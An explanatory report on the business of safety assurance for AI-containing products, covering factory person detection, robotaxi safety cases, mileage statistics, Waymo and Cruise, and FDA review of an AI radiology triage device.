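# Commercial opportunities in safety assurance for products that contain AI

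## What it means to assure a product that contains AI

Safety assurance means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use and presenting that evidence to the people who have to rely on it. Aircraft makers, railways and machine builders have done this for decades, and test laboratories, inspectors and certifiers are paid to do part of it. Many products, including cars, medical devices, factory machines and business software, now contain an AI component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Somebody still has to show that the whole product is safe enough to sell, insure or use, and it is not obvious who will pay for that.

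Factories usually protect people from robot arms with a cage or a light barrier, and many robots also run well below their top speed. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes a replacement under development at a Fraunhofer research institute in Munich. A camera watches the area around the arm, and a learned model decides whether a person is in it. The arm stops if the model detects a worker but keeps working if it detects one of the automated vehicles that carry goods around the hall, since a collision between the two machines would hurt nobody. This lets the factory run the robot faster, but it makes the worker's safety depend on the model's ability to tell a person from a vehicle.

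A person within reach of the moving arm is a hazard. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, and risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. System safety is the engineering discipline of finding how a particular system could cause harm and reducing that risk to an accepted level. For the robot arm, the Fraunhofer team's risk assessment produced one top requirement, that a forceful collision with a worker must be improbable. The team then divides this requirement among physical safeguards, ordinary software and the learned model. It also writes down the conditions in which the system has to work, for instance that people in the hall walk at up to 1.6 metres per second. If the camera and model together take half a second to react, a worker walking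 at that speed comes 80 centimetres closer before the arm begins to brake.

Bloomfield and Rushby use "assurance" to mean a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound, such as one in a million demands. A safety case is the document that sets out the argument and evidence for such a claim. Improving the model helps, but the model is not assured until there is a defensible bound on its failures.

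"AI safety" also refers to work on long-term societal risk, meaning harm from AI to society at large, including catastrophe, that nobody can trace to one product failing in one setting. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that much discussion of AI concerns such "existential" threats, and argue that lesser but widespread hazards will arise as near-term AI is built into other systems.

### Who checks, and who pays

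Conformity assessment means checking a product, process or organisation against stated requirements. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) distinguish its component activities. In testing, a laboratory follows a set procedure and reports data. For example, it might send a dummy into the robot's work area several thousand times and record how often the arm stopped. In inspection, an expert examines a design or an installation and may use professional judgement, such as deciding whether the camera's position leaves a blind corner. In an audit, someone reviews records. None of these activities includes a formal statement that the product meets the requirements. That statement is called a supplier's declaration of conformity if the maker issues it, and certification if an independent body does.

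An accreditation body assesses whether laboratories and certifiers are themselves competent and impartial. Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS, describes its role as checking the checkers.

The maker of the robot typically pays the laboratory and the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body. UKAS, a not-for-profit organisation, generally finances its accreditation work from customers' fees, according to *Accreditation*, guidance from Britain's Department for Business and Trade. The factory owner who buys the robot pays for all of this in the price. The value of a certificate depends largely on the body that issued it, and a certifier does not always need accreditation to open for business. The department reports concern in the British industry about a growing number of organisations that sell certification without it.

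The maker chooses and pays its own certifier, which is an obvious conflict of interest, and there is good experimental evidence that this does damage. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and Ryan (2013) report a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard when the true figures were typically higher. When the researchers changed the market to give auditors a reason to be accurate, the auditors reported more truthfully. Pollution audits differ from product certification, but most product certifiers are paid in the same way, and the experiment suggests that the arrangement can be fixed.

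Certificates also differ in what they cover. A product certificate for the person detector would state that its design meets a standard. The certifier might later test units taken from the market, a practice known as surveillance. A process certificate would cover a way of working, such as how the developer collects and checks training images. A certificate for an organisation covers its management system. One of the most common is for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, but a company can hold it and still ship a poor detector. A certificate for a person states that an engineer or auditor has the skills for a job.

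Buyers can easily mistake one of these for another. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a procedure that assesses both how an organisation developed its AI system and how the system performs, because they regard each as an incomplete signal of quality. They acknowledge that the procedure assumes a link between good process and good results and does not test it. This is a reason to be careful with certificates that cover only a process or an organisation. Those are also the certificates that a certifier can most easily sell across many industries.

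A machine that works in a factory may still be far from certified, as two recent systems show. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot cell in which a neural-network safety monitor watches a stop zone and a surrounding slow-down zone 30 to 60 centimetres deep. The robot halts if the network estimates that something fills more than 0.1% of the stop zone, and slows to 70% of normal speed if only the outer zone is occupied. The monitor intervened repeatedly during a real factory deployment as workers came to load and unload parts, but its developers still call it a research prototype because certification would require more rigorous validation against industrial safety standards. The chipmaker NVIDIA advertises an autonomous forklift with cameras that form a virtual fence, and says that the German testing company TÜV Rheinland successfully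 inspected the "safety concept". A favourable inspection of a concept is useful to a maker early on, but it falls well short of certifying the forklift.

### Why learned components are hard to assure

Bloomfield and Rushby show why testing alone cannot assure a product whose failures must be very rare. A catastrophic failure should not occur in the life of an airliner type's whole fleet, which is roughly 100 million to a billion flights, so the failure rate must be no more than about one in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, the best available estimate of its chance of surviving another *n* hours is about one half. (If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, the chance of surviving *m* more hours is *n*/(*n* + *m*).) To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test would have to last around a billion hours,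 or 115,000 years. Running a thousand copies side by side would still take more than a century.

A robot arm does not have to meet an airliner's target. For a target of one failure in a million hours, which Bloomfield and Rushby would call modest assurance, the same arithmetic requires a million hours of testing, and a thousand copies could complete those in six weeks. But this works only if the tests are a random sample of real use, someone judges every result correctly, no test fails, and future use resembles past use. In a factory, a change as small as new overalls for the workers can break that last condition.

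Airliners do get certified, because engineers have a second kind of evidence. They write down what the system must do, derive a design from it, and show that the finished software does what the design requires and nothing else that could cause harm. This gives them reason to believe, before testing begins, that the system contains few faults or none, which greatly reduces the testing they need. With 95% confidence that a system is free of faults, *n* hours without failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more hours without failure. Engineers can then expand the fleet in steps. Testing for 10,000 hours without failure covers the 100,000 hours that a small first fleet might fly in a year, and a year of flying without failure supports a larger fleet the next year.

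With a learned model, the second kind of evidence is mostly missing. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the model does well on its examples, and developers hope it will do equally well on similar cases. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method to guarantee this. They acknowledge progress in linking clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but consider it some way short of the understanding that assurance needs.

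The difficulty starts before training, because engineers use machine learning when they cannot write an exact specification, and nobody can write one for what a person looks like to a camera. Kurzidem and colleagues write that the training data represent the specification, so an inspector has only a collection of images to check the detector against. The Fraunhofer team found it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the model from the top-level requirement about collisions, and instead works in repeated rounds of data collection, training, evaluation and repair. Machinery standards set the same requirements for AI as for conventional software but offer little guidance on how to meet them, so the team borrowed its method from ISO/PAS 8800, a document for road vehicles. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US National Academies expert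 committee, likewise concludes that existing government guidance on AI cannot adequately address the stringent requirements of safety-critical systems.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose to trust the AI component as little as possible. In what they call the dependability perspective, designers surround the learned part with simpler conventional parts, or guards, that check its behaviour during operation and overrule it if necessary. This is easy for a drone that is safe anywhere inside a permitted block of airspace, because an ordinary navigation system can tell when the drone is about to leave and steer it back. The assurance then rests almost entirely on the navigation system rather than the AI. In the alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, designers try to establish confidence in the model itself by training and examining it carefully. Bloomfield and Rushby expect most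 real systems to fall between the two.

Guards are difficult to use when the AI component's job is to perceive. A guard needs its own picture of the world, and if that picture comes from another learned model, that model needs assurance too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Uber test car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds, the car's software variously classified her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, so it never correctly predicted her path. Developers now have better ways of combining sensors, but nobody knows how to assure them.

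The robot arm has the same problem on a smaller scale. A light barrier works well without AI, but the factory wants to remove it because it cannot distinguish a worker from a vehicle. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, the project behind the person detector, adds conventional motion detection to catch people whom the model might miss because they are partly hidden or wear unfamiliar protective gear. Two different detectors are very likely better than one, but it is hard to say by how much. Both could miss a worker who stands still in unfamiliar clothing. If each misses one person in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both miss only one in 100 million, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate independence.

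In late 2025 Fraunhofer IKS presented the prototype to machine builders and to representatives of TÜV, the German inspection organisations, and it still describes the safety of AI components as an open issue. Firms that want to sell assurance therefore have no settled checklist to work through at a fixed price, and much of the present work is probably closer to giving engineering advice than to issuing certificates. But the work recurs. The National Academies note that most safety standards and regulations already require makers to test and re-certify a system when they change it, and developers of learned models change them often.

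### Why the evidence can be sold

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of why a credible check is worth paying for. Its example is the used car, whose owner knows its quality while the buyer does not. Suppose quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at *x*, and a buyer would value the same car at 1.5*x*. Any sale at a price between those two values would leave both better off. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, and a car of that quality is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer. At a price above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. Buyers therefore turn down every price, and no cars are sold.

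Someone who can identify a car of quality *x* and credibly vouch for it recovers a gain of 0.5*x*, and Akerlof points out that such people may profit by up to that amount. This limits what a certifier can charge. Certifiers also compete with guarantees and brand names, which assure buyers of quality too. A robot maker with a well-known brand and a generous warranty may see little need for a certificate that a start-up could not do without.

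Akerlof's argument fits AI components less well than used cars because it assumes that the seller knows the product's quality. The maker of a person detector knows more about it than the factory does, but may not know how often it will miss someone. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the British government's advisers at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), divides assurance into an information problem, finding out whether a system deserves trust, and a communication problem, conveying the answer to others. Akerlof's certifier mainly solves the communication problem, whereas an assurer of AI components has to solve both, which costs more.

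In Akerlof's model, trade collapses only if one side knows more than the other. When buyer and seller share the same estimate of quality, cars sell at a price that reflects it. A maker and a factory owner who are equally unsure about a detector can therefore do business without a certifier, and the person whom the arm might hit is not a party to the sale. Demand for assurance then has to come from something other than the buyer's own wish to know the quality. The likely sources are law, buyers' requirements, insurance and liability.

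Law is the most direct source of demand for assurance. US rules, for example, require third-party testing of children's products, which creates a market for laboratories. But a law that requires safety may create very little third-party business if it accepts the maker's own declaration. Carnahan and Phelps say such declarations are usual where a defect would have minor consequences, or where there are suitable penalties or ways to remove bad products from the market.

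Buyers can write the same requirement into a contract, and the Department for Business and Trade lists winning such contracts as one reason for firms to use accreditation and conformity assessment. How useful the requirement is depends on how well the buyer understands what to ask for. CDEI found that early demand for AI assurance came mainly from worries about reputation, and warned that firms could commission only the checks that make them look good.

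Akerlof used the lemons problem to explain why Americans over 65 struggled to buy medical insurance. As the premium rises, healthy people drop out and the insurer is left with the worst risks. An insurer that cannot tell a careful robot maker from a careless one has the same problem, so it has a reason to insist on an outside check before it writes a policy.

Makers who fear having to pay liability claims for injuries want evidence of safety, both to prevent accidents and to defend themselves afterwards. CDEI counts uncertainty about who will be liable for harm among the pressures on organisations that use AI. A maker may decide, however, that its own engineers can supply the evidence.

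## Driverless vehicles and the safety case

A robotaxi is a hired car with no human driver. It relies on learned models to find pedestrians, read signs and predict what other drivers will do. Most of the people it could hurt are not its customers. Driving it a long way and counting the crashes works fairly well for assessing the risk of minor crashes, but deaths are so rare that a company cannot drive far enough before launch to learn anything useful about them.

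### How many miles would be enough

If a car has a probability *p* of causing a death on each mile, independently of every other mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without causing a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−*pn*). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, a developer needs a death-free record long enough that a car with rate *p* would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it. Setting e^(−*pn*) = 0.05 gives *n* = 2.996/*p*, or about 3/*p*.

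*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), published by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the American rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

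The target has hardly changed since, but the fleets have driven far more miles. The rate for 2025 was 1.10, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, so 3/*p* is now about 273 million miles. Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles by 2015, and their successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

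Waymo is further from meeting the requirement than this suggests, because 3/*p* applies only to a record with no deaths. Zipper (2026) reports in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that by the time Waymo had driven 127 million miles, its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes, though they were not directly responsible for either. The required mileage rises from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p* after one death and 6.3/*p* after two, so with two deaths on its record Waymo would need some 570 million miles. It cannot leave out crashes that were someone else's fault, because the human death rate includes those too.

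Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley whom Zipper interviewed, divided the miles by the deaths and got a worse rate than the average American driver's. Two deaths are too few to support that conclusion either. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles, so the record is consistent with a death rate anywhere from a fifth of the average to five times the average. The comparison is also skewed in both directions. It makes Waymo look worse because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while any fatal crash that involves a Waymo counts against Waymo. It makes Waymo look better because its cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, and in California they run empty for about half their mileage.

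Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to judge deaths alone. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, told Zipper that clear comparisons would take around 2 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and be involved in about 96 deaths to measure a death rate like today's to within 20%. Waymo had covered 170 million miles by December 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). It added about 17 million a month in the first half of 2026. At that pace it would reach 2 billion miles in early 2035 and take more than thirty further years to reach 8.8 billion, although the fleet is growing. Apollo Go, the largest Chinese rival whose mileage is public, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless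 miles. Outsiders can learn very little from those miles because the Chinese government does not publish crash data.

Injuries are common enough to measure. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reached a similar result with its own method. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) excluded incidents too trivial for a human driver to report and found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, and it makes a lower death rate likely but does not establish one. IIHS could do the calculation only for Waymo, because companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage.

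All this evidence also comes after the cars are on the road, and it mixes old and new software. Waymo's figures pool every release. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad update could make a safe car dangerous overnight. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports another recall in June 2026, after several cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. At 17 million miles a month, Waymo would have to keep one release unchanged for 16 months, without a death, to satisfy 3/*p*, and no developer of learned software is going to leave a release unchanged for that long.

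A post to a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, fairly objects that Kalra and Paddock, in their calculation, treat the car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage, whereas nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. It is more realistic to ask how much the mileage adds to the confidence engineers already had. But then somebody has to collect the earlier evidence, show how it supports the safety claim, and persuade other people that it is sound.

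### Claim, argument, evidence

A safety case has three parts: a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is what is supposed to be true, for instance that the car will stop at stop signs. The evidence is whatever the engineers have measured or analysed, and the argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough. Engineers split a large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. For example, the car will stop at the sign if it detects the sign in time, the planning software responds and the brakes work, and each of these smaller claims needs its own evidence.

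Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, describe building a safety case as a series of questions for an engineer: what do I want to claim, how can I prove it, what doubts do I have, and how does the design deal with each doubt? For example, the engineer may doubt that the car will recognise a stop sign with snow on it. Giving the car a map of known stop signs partly resolves that doubt, but the engineers then need evidence that the map is up to date. The safety case diagram for a whole vehicle can be a hundred times the size of a textbook example.

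The top claim in Waymo's safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo (2025) has published the twelve acceptance criteria it applies before its software goes on the road, and it has also published its method for building a safety case, but not the case itself. A company spokesperson, quoted in *Waymo safety case autonomous vehicles av robotaxi*, said that real cases usually go to regulators because they contain sensitive business information. When someone asked on the safety engineers' mailing list whether Waymo had a public, externally verified case, Ladkin (2025) replied in *Waymo cars coming to London* that he did not know. Passengers and insurers therefore have to rely on the word of Waymo or of an outsider to whom it has given access.

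Engineers use four main standards when they build a safety case for a car, and each deals with a different way the car can become unsafe.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers faults. It addresses whether the electronics and software do what the specification requires, and what happens when a part such as a memory chip fails. Carmakers grade each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it, and apply stricter methods to the worse grades. ISO 21448, a full standard since 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken, as can happen when a low sun blinds a camera that is working as designed.

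ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this to components that learn from data. It sets out principles for building an argument specific to each project, rather than a checklist. In a passage that Joyce and colleagues quote, it states that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Such a standard creates work for consultants, since two competent engineers can follow it and produce different arguments.

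The US standards organisation UL first published UL 4600 in 2020, with Koopman as its main author. The standard covers the safety case for the whole autonomous product. It has long lists of what the case must address, including many things that a human driver used to take care of, such as noticing that a door is open. It sets no pass mark for performance, but it does require an independent assessment. The assessor may work for the manufacturer if sufficiently separate from the development team, so a company can follow UL 4600 in full without hiring anyone from outside.

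### A stop-sign detector, step by step

BSI, the British standards body, has published a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies one round of the process to a model that finds traffic signs in camera images.

The safety case starts with the vehicle rather than the model. Engineers use a conventional safety analysis to decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They then work out how far away the car must detect a sign to brake comfortably, allowing for its top speed and a bad road surface. This gives three requirements for the model. It must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one lies within 80 metres on the car's path, almost never report a sign that is not there, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. False alarms matter because a car that brakes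 for no reason may be hit from behind.

An image model doesn't measure in metres or miles, so the engineers next translate these requirements into a score that they can compute from images. Hawkins uses mean average precision, which combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. The model must score at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare and when something hides up to half of the sign. Somebody must then justify the translation by showing that a box inaccurate enough to break the 1.2-metre rule would also fail the score.

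In the example, the team next prepares about 52,000 images of signs in 43 classes. The images were collected on German roads, but the car will drive on British ones, so the team removes signs that do not occur in Britain. It also checks that the camera is comparable and trains its labellers to draw each box around the whole sign, even if a branch covers part of it. There are too few images with heavy rain, so the team makes more, partly with generative AI, and inspects a random sample of them.

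The developers take a network from a self-driving truck and train it further, producing many candidate models. They discard those that don't meet the requirements and choose from the rest by weighing missed signs against false alarms. They also keep a log of their decisions and reasons, which an assessor can read later.

People who had no part in the development then build a separate set of images for verification. They include difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale, and beyond that it fails. The team can improve the model or ask the vehicle's designers to forbid driving in thicker fog.

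This is much more informative than a count of miles, and it can be done before launch. It also gives an outside reviewer plenty to question, such as the requirement that the model detect the sign in 95% of frames. A car at 25 miles per hour covers 80 metres in about seven seconds, so a camera taking ten frames a second would record about 70 images of the sign. Missing three or four of those at random would do no harm. But a model that detects nineteen signs in every frame and misses the twentieth in every frame also scores 95%, and the car will drive straight through a junction. The requirement is adequate only if someone shows that the misses are scattered, but a faded sign or a low sun will tend to spoil many frames in a row.

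### What firms sell, and to whom

Simulation and validation software is probably the largest of these businesses, because developers use it every day. It lets them repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times, change the weather, and rerun all the tests after an update. Applied Intuition, a Californian company, began with simulation tools for carmakers and has since expanded into vehicle software and defence. It raised $600 million in June 2025 at a valuation of $15 billion. Its customers are mainly companies that would rather buy such tools, whereas Waymo, the biggest American operator, builds its own.

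Simulation also needs assurance. Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replacing the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These figures are impressive if the simulated cars and pedestrians behave like real ones, and someone has to check that they do.

Consultants sell help with the standards. Joyce and his co-authors work for one such firm, Critical Systems Labs, which offers its methods to aerospace, rail and nuclear companies as well as carmakers. Selling to several industries is sensible because there are few robotaxi developers and most of ISO/PAS 8800 is not specific to cars. BSI sells the standards themselves.

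Independent review is the service closest to certification, and Waymo's is the best documented example. Waymo (2024) announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had reviewed its programme for emergency services that year. TÜV SÜD found that the programme "meets industry standards", according to *Waymo robotaxi first responder tuv sud analysis* (2024). In November 2025 Waymo (2025) announced two further audits, which had taken several months.

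One audit covered the safety case programme. TÜV SÜD read the policies for writing claims, finding evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to see whether they followed those policies. It confirmed that the programme met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases, and guidance from AVSC, an industry consortium. The other audit covered remote assistance, in which a car that is unsure of a situation asks a human for information. The auditors spent several days watching that operation and compared it with another AVSC document.

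Both audits examined processes, and neither measured how often the cars crash. TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo has a proper way of making and checking safety claims, not that the claims are true. The audit criteria came largely from the industry, and Waymo's head of safety best practices has said that the company spent years informing them. Waymo also announced the results itself.

Two incidents soon showed the limits of the audits. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. Zipper reports that Waymo answered questions about its remote staff by pointing to the audit. The journalist Junko Yoshida replied that nobody outside the company seemed to know how many remote operators there were for each car, or where they worked. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica. The crash is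 under federal investigation (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026). These incidents do not prove that the audits were badly done, because the audits covered Waymo's procedures and not the behaviour of its cars.

Waymo's announcement gives no price, and fees for such reviews are seldom public. As a rough guess, four auditors working for six months at $1,500 a day each would cost about $750,000. That would be a good contract for a testing company and a trivial expense for Waymo, but the United States has perhaps half a dozen serious developers of driverless vehicles. Even if all of them bought two such audits a year, the market would be worth less than $10 million. It will grow only if reviews become deeper or more frequent, or if the law starts to require them.

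### Who has to ask for an outside assessor

Since the 1960s, carmakers in the United States have certified their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, does not approve a model before it goes on sale. The agency can investigate defects afterwards and force a recall. Its standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none covers how well software drives. A conventional car fitted with a self-driving system can therefore be legal at federal level even if nobody outside the company has examined how it drives.

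In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme that would require applicants to supply an independent assessment of their safety case and safety management. This would give assessors a recognised role, but only with companies that joined.

States decide who may operate driverless vehicles on their roads. California is among the strictest and requires permits from two agencies, the Department of Motor Vehicles for the vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission for carrying passengers. The department's draft rules of December 2015 would have created a market for outside testing by requiring a demonstration test by a third-party organisation, but the rules that took effect in 2018 relied instead on the manufacturer's own certification and test data. Operators write the safety plan they file for the passenger permit, as Waymo (2024) did when it updated its plan that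 January. Texas introduced a state authorisation under a law passed in 2025, but it rests largely on written statements from the operator.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, requires the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving before anyone can use it that way. The safety principles under the Act must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is harder to meet than the American average, which includes people who are drunk or asleep. If careful drivers cause half as many deaths per mile, 3/*p* doubles to about 545 million miles, which strengthens the case for relying on other evidence. A named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and withholding safety information from the government or giving false information can be a crime.

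The Act creates demand for evidence, but it is less certain how much of the work will go to private assessors, because the state examines the evidence first. Its Vehicle Certification Agency already approves new car models and charges manufacturers for it. Makers may well hire consultants to prepare an application, and Ladkin expects London to need its own safety case, separate from those for California and Arizona. But the Act does not require every maker to hire a private certifier, whereas European law requires a notified body for some machinery. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, and much depends on the detailed regulations.

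For now, robotaxi operators mostly buy outside review voluntarily, but they have a strong commercial reason to do so. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the first death clearly Waymo's fault would threaten the survival of the company and perhaps the whole industry.

### What outside review could have done for Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor in 2023. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it usually did after a minor crash. It dragged her about 20 feet, but she survived.

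When Cruise staff described the crash to regulators, they did not make clear that the car had dragged the victim. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, saying among other things that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision. Zipper puts the settlement with the victim at roughly $10 million. NHTSA later imposed a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports, and Cruise paid $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. These sums were small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into the business, which it closed in December 2024.

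A good outside reviewer might have caught the design error. The safety case needed a claim about what the car does after a crash, and an experienced assessor would probably have asked how the car confirmed that nobody was underneath before it moved, which it did not do. But a review like the one Waymo bought, which looks at how a company manages its claims, could have passed Cruise's procedures without anyone asking about that manoeuvre. The two kinds of review differ in whether the contract covers the content of the safety argument.

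The right claim is also more complicated than "after a collision, the car stays where it is". In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot. The car then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted it off. A reviewer who checked only that the car stops would have approved this behavior. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made their software more cautious about moving after they studied the Cruise crash.

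Cruise's failure to tell regulators everything did it more damage than the crash, and a safety case has little to do with what a company discloses afterwards. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the technical causes. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. Both reports appeared in January 2024, after Cruise had lost its permits and its chief executive. An assessor with access to the crash data and a duty to report to the regulator could have made a difference in the first days, but no American rule gave anyone that job. Britain addresses the same problem without an assessor, by making it a crime to withhold safety information.

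A crash in Dallas in August 2026 began in a similar way. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo, which had already slowed to about 5 miles per hour. He struck the side of the car and later died in hospital. Waymo said that the car stopped at once, and it told the police and the public the car's speed and the distance at which the car had detected him. The police said that nobody was at fault. The crash was physically easier to handle than the one in San Francisco because the man did not end up under the car, so it is weak evidence that Waymo's software would have handled Cruise's crash better. It is stronger evidence for the value of prompt disclosure, which Waymo could provide without paying an auditor.

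## AI medical devices and the plan for hospital testing laboratories

In the United States, the maker of a medical device that carries more than a low risk generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. A company whose software searches brain scans for bleeding must therefore give the FDA evidence, whereas robotaxi operators mostly decide for themselves how much outside review to buy. This requirement creates steady demand for evidence. But the FDA reviews a device before sale, often using data from a few hospitals, and a model that works well there may work badly elsewhere. In late 2023 a group of researchers and officials proposed a national network of testing laboratories, which hospitals and developers would use voluntarily, to address this problem.

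### One device's route through the FDA

Aidoc, an Israeli company, sells software that helps radiologists decide which scans to read first. One of its products, BriefCase-Triage: CARE Multi-triage CT Body, searches CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for eleven urgent conditions, including appendicitis, a blocked bowel and injuries to the liver or spleen. When it finds possible signs of one, it notifies the radiologist and shows a small preview image.

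Aidoc took the 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe. Aidoc's predicate was its own earlier version of BriefCase-Triage, which the FDA had cleared in May 2025 and which looks only for a tear in the wall of the aorta. The new product does not look for that condition. In the summary that the FDA (2026) published with its clearance letter, Aidoc argued that both products flag urgent scans and adapt a large general-purpose image model to the task, and that their differences do not raise different questions of safety.

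The FDA agreed. This is a generous idea of equivalence, but defensible because the software does so little by itself. The radiologist still has to read every scan in full, flagged or not, and so acts as the kind of guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. If the software misses a case of appendicitis, that scan should still be read in its ordinary turn. The argument is weaker if radiologists start to read unflagged scans less carefully. Reading one scan sooner also means reading another later, although Aidoc says its software gives no case a lower priority.

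Aidoc tested the software on 1,769 scans from six American sites, with three senior radiologists as the reference. Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, lists the results as area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the software scores a random scan with the condition higher than a random scan without it. Guessing would earn 0.5 and a perfect model would earn 1. The target was above 0.95, and the software reached 0.999 for liver injury, 0.998 for kidney injury and 0.989 for pelvic fracture.

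These are very good results, but a hospital cannot tell from an AUC how many false alarms to expect. Suppose the software wrongly flags each condition on 2% of the scans that do not show it, and that these errors are independent. A product that looks for one condition would then raise a false alarm on 2% of normal scans, while one that looks for eleven would raise at least one on about 20% (1 − 0.98¹¹).

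The FDA received the filing on 17 September 2025 and cleared the device on 7 January 2026, 112 days later, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database. A 510(k) filed today costs $28,653, or $7,163 for a small firm, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page. A De Novo request, for new kinds of device with no predicate, costs $191,020. Full premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, costs $636,732. Most manufacturers also pay $13,785 a year to register.

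These fees are small for an established company. Aidoc made 34 filings between 2018 and 2026, all successful, according to *K253265 BriefCase-Triage*, a public record of one of them. Even at today's full rate, 34 filings would cost about $974,000. Makers probably spend much more on the evidence, because they need scans from several hospitals, senior radiologists to label them, and people to run the study and write it up. Consultancies, contract research companies and suppliers of medical images sell these services. In the European Union the review is also a business, because notified bodies carry it out for a fee. The FDA has a small equivalent, in which an accredited private reviewer examines certain 510(k) filings and the FDA waives its own fee, but Aidoc did not use it for K253265.

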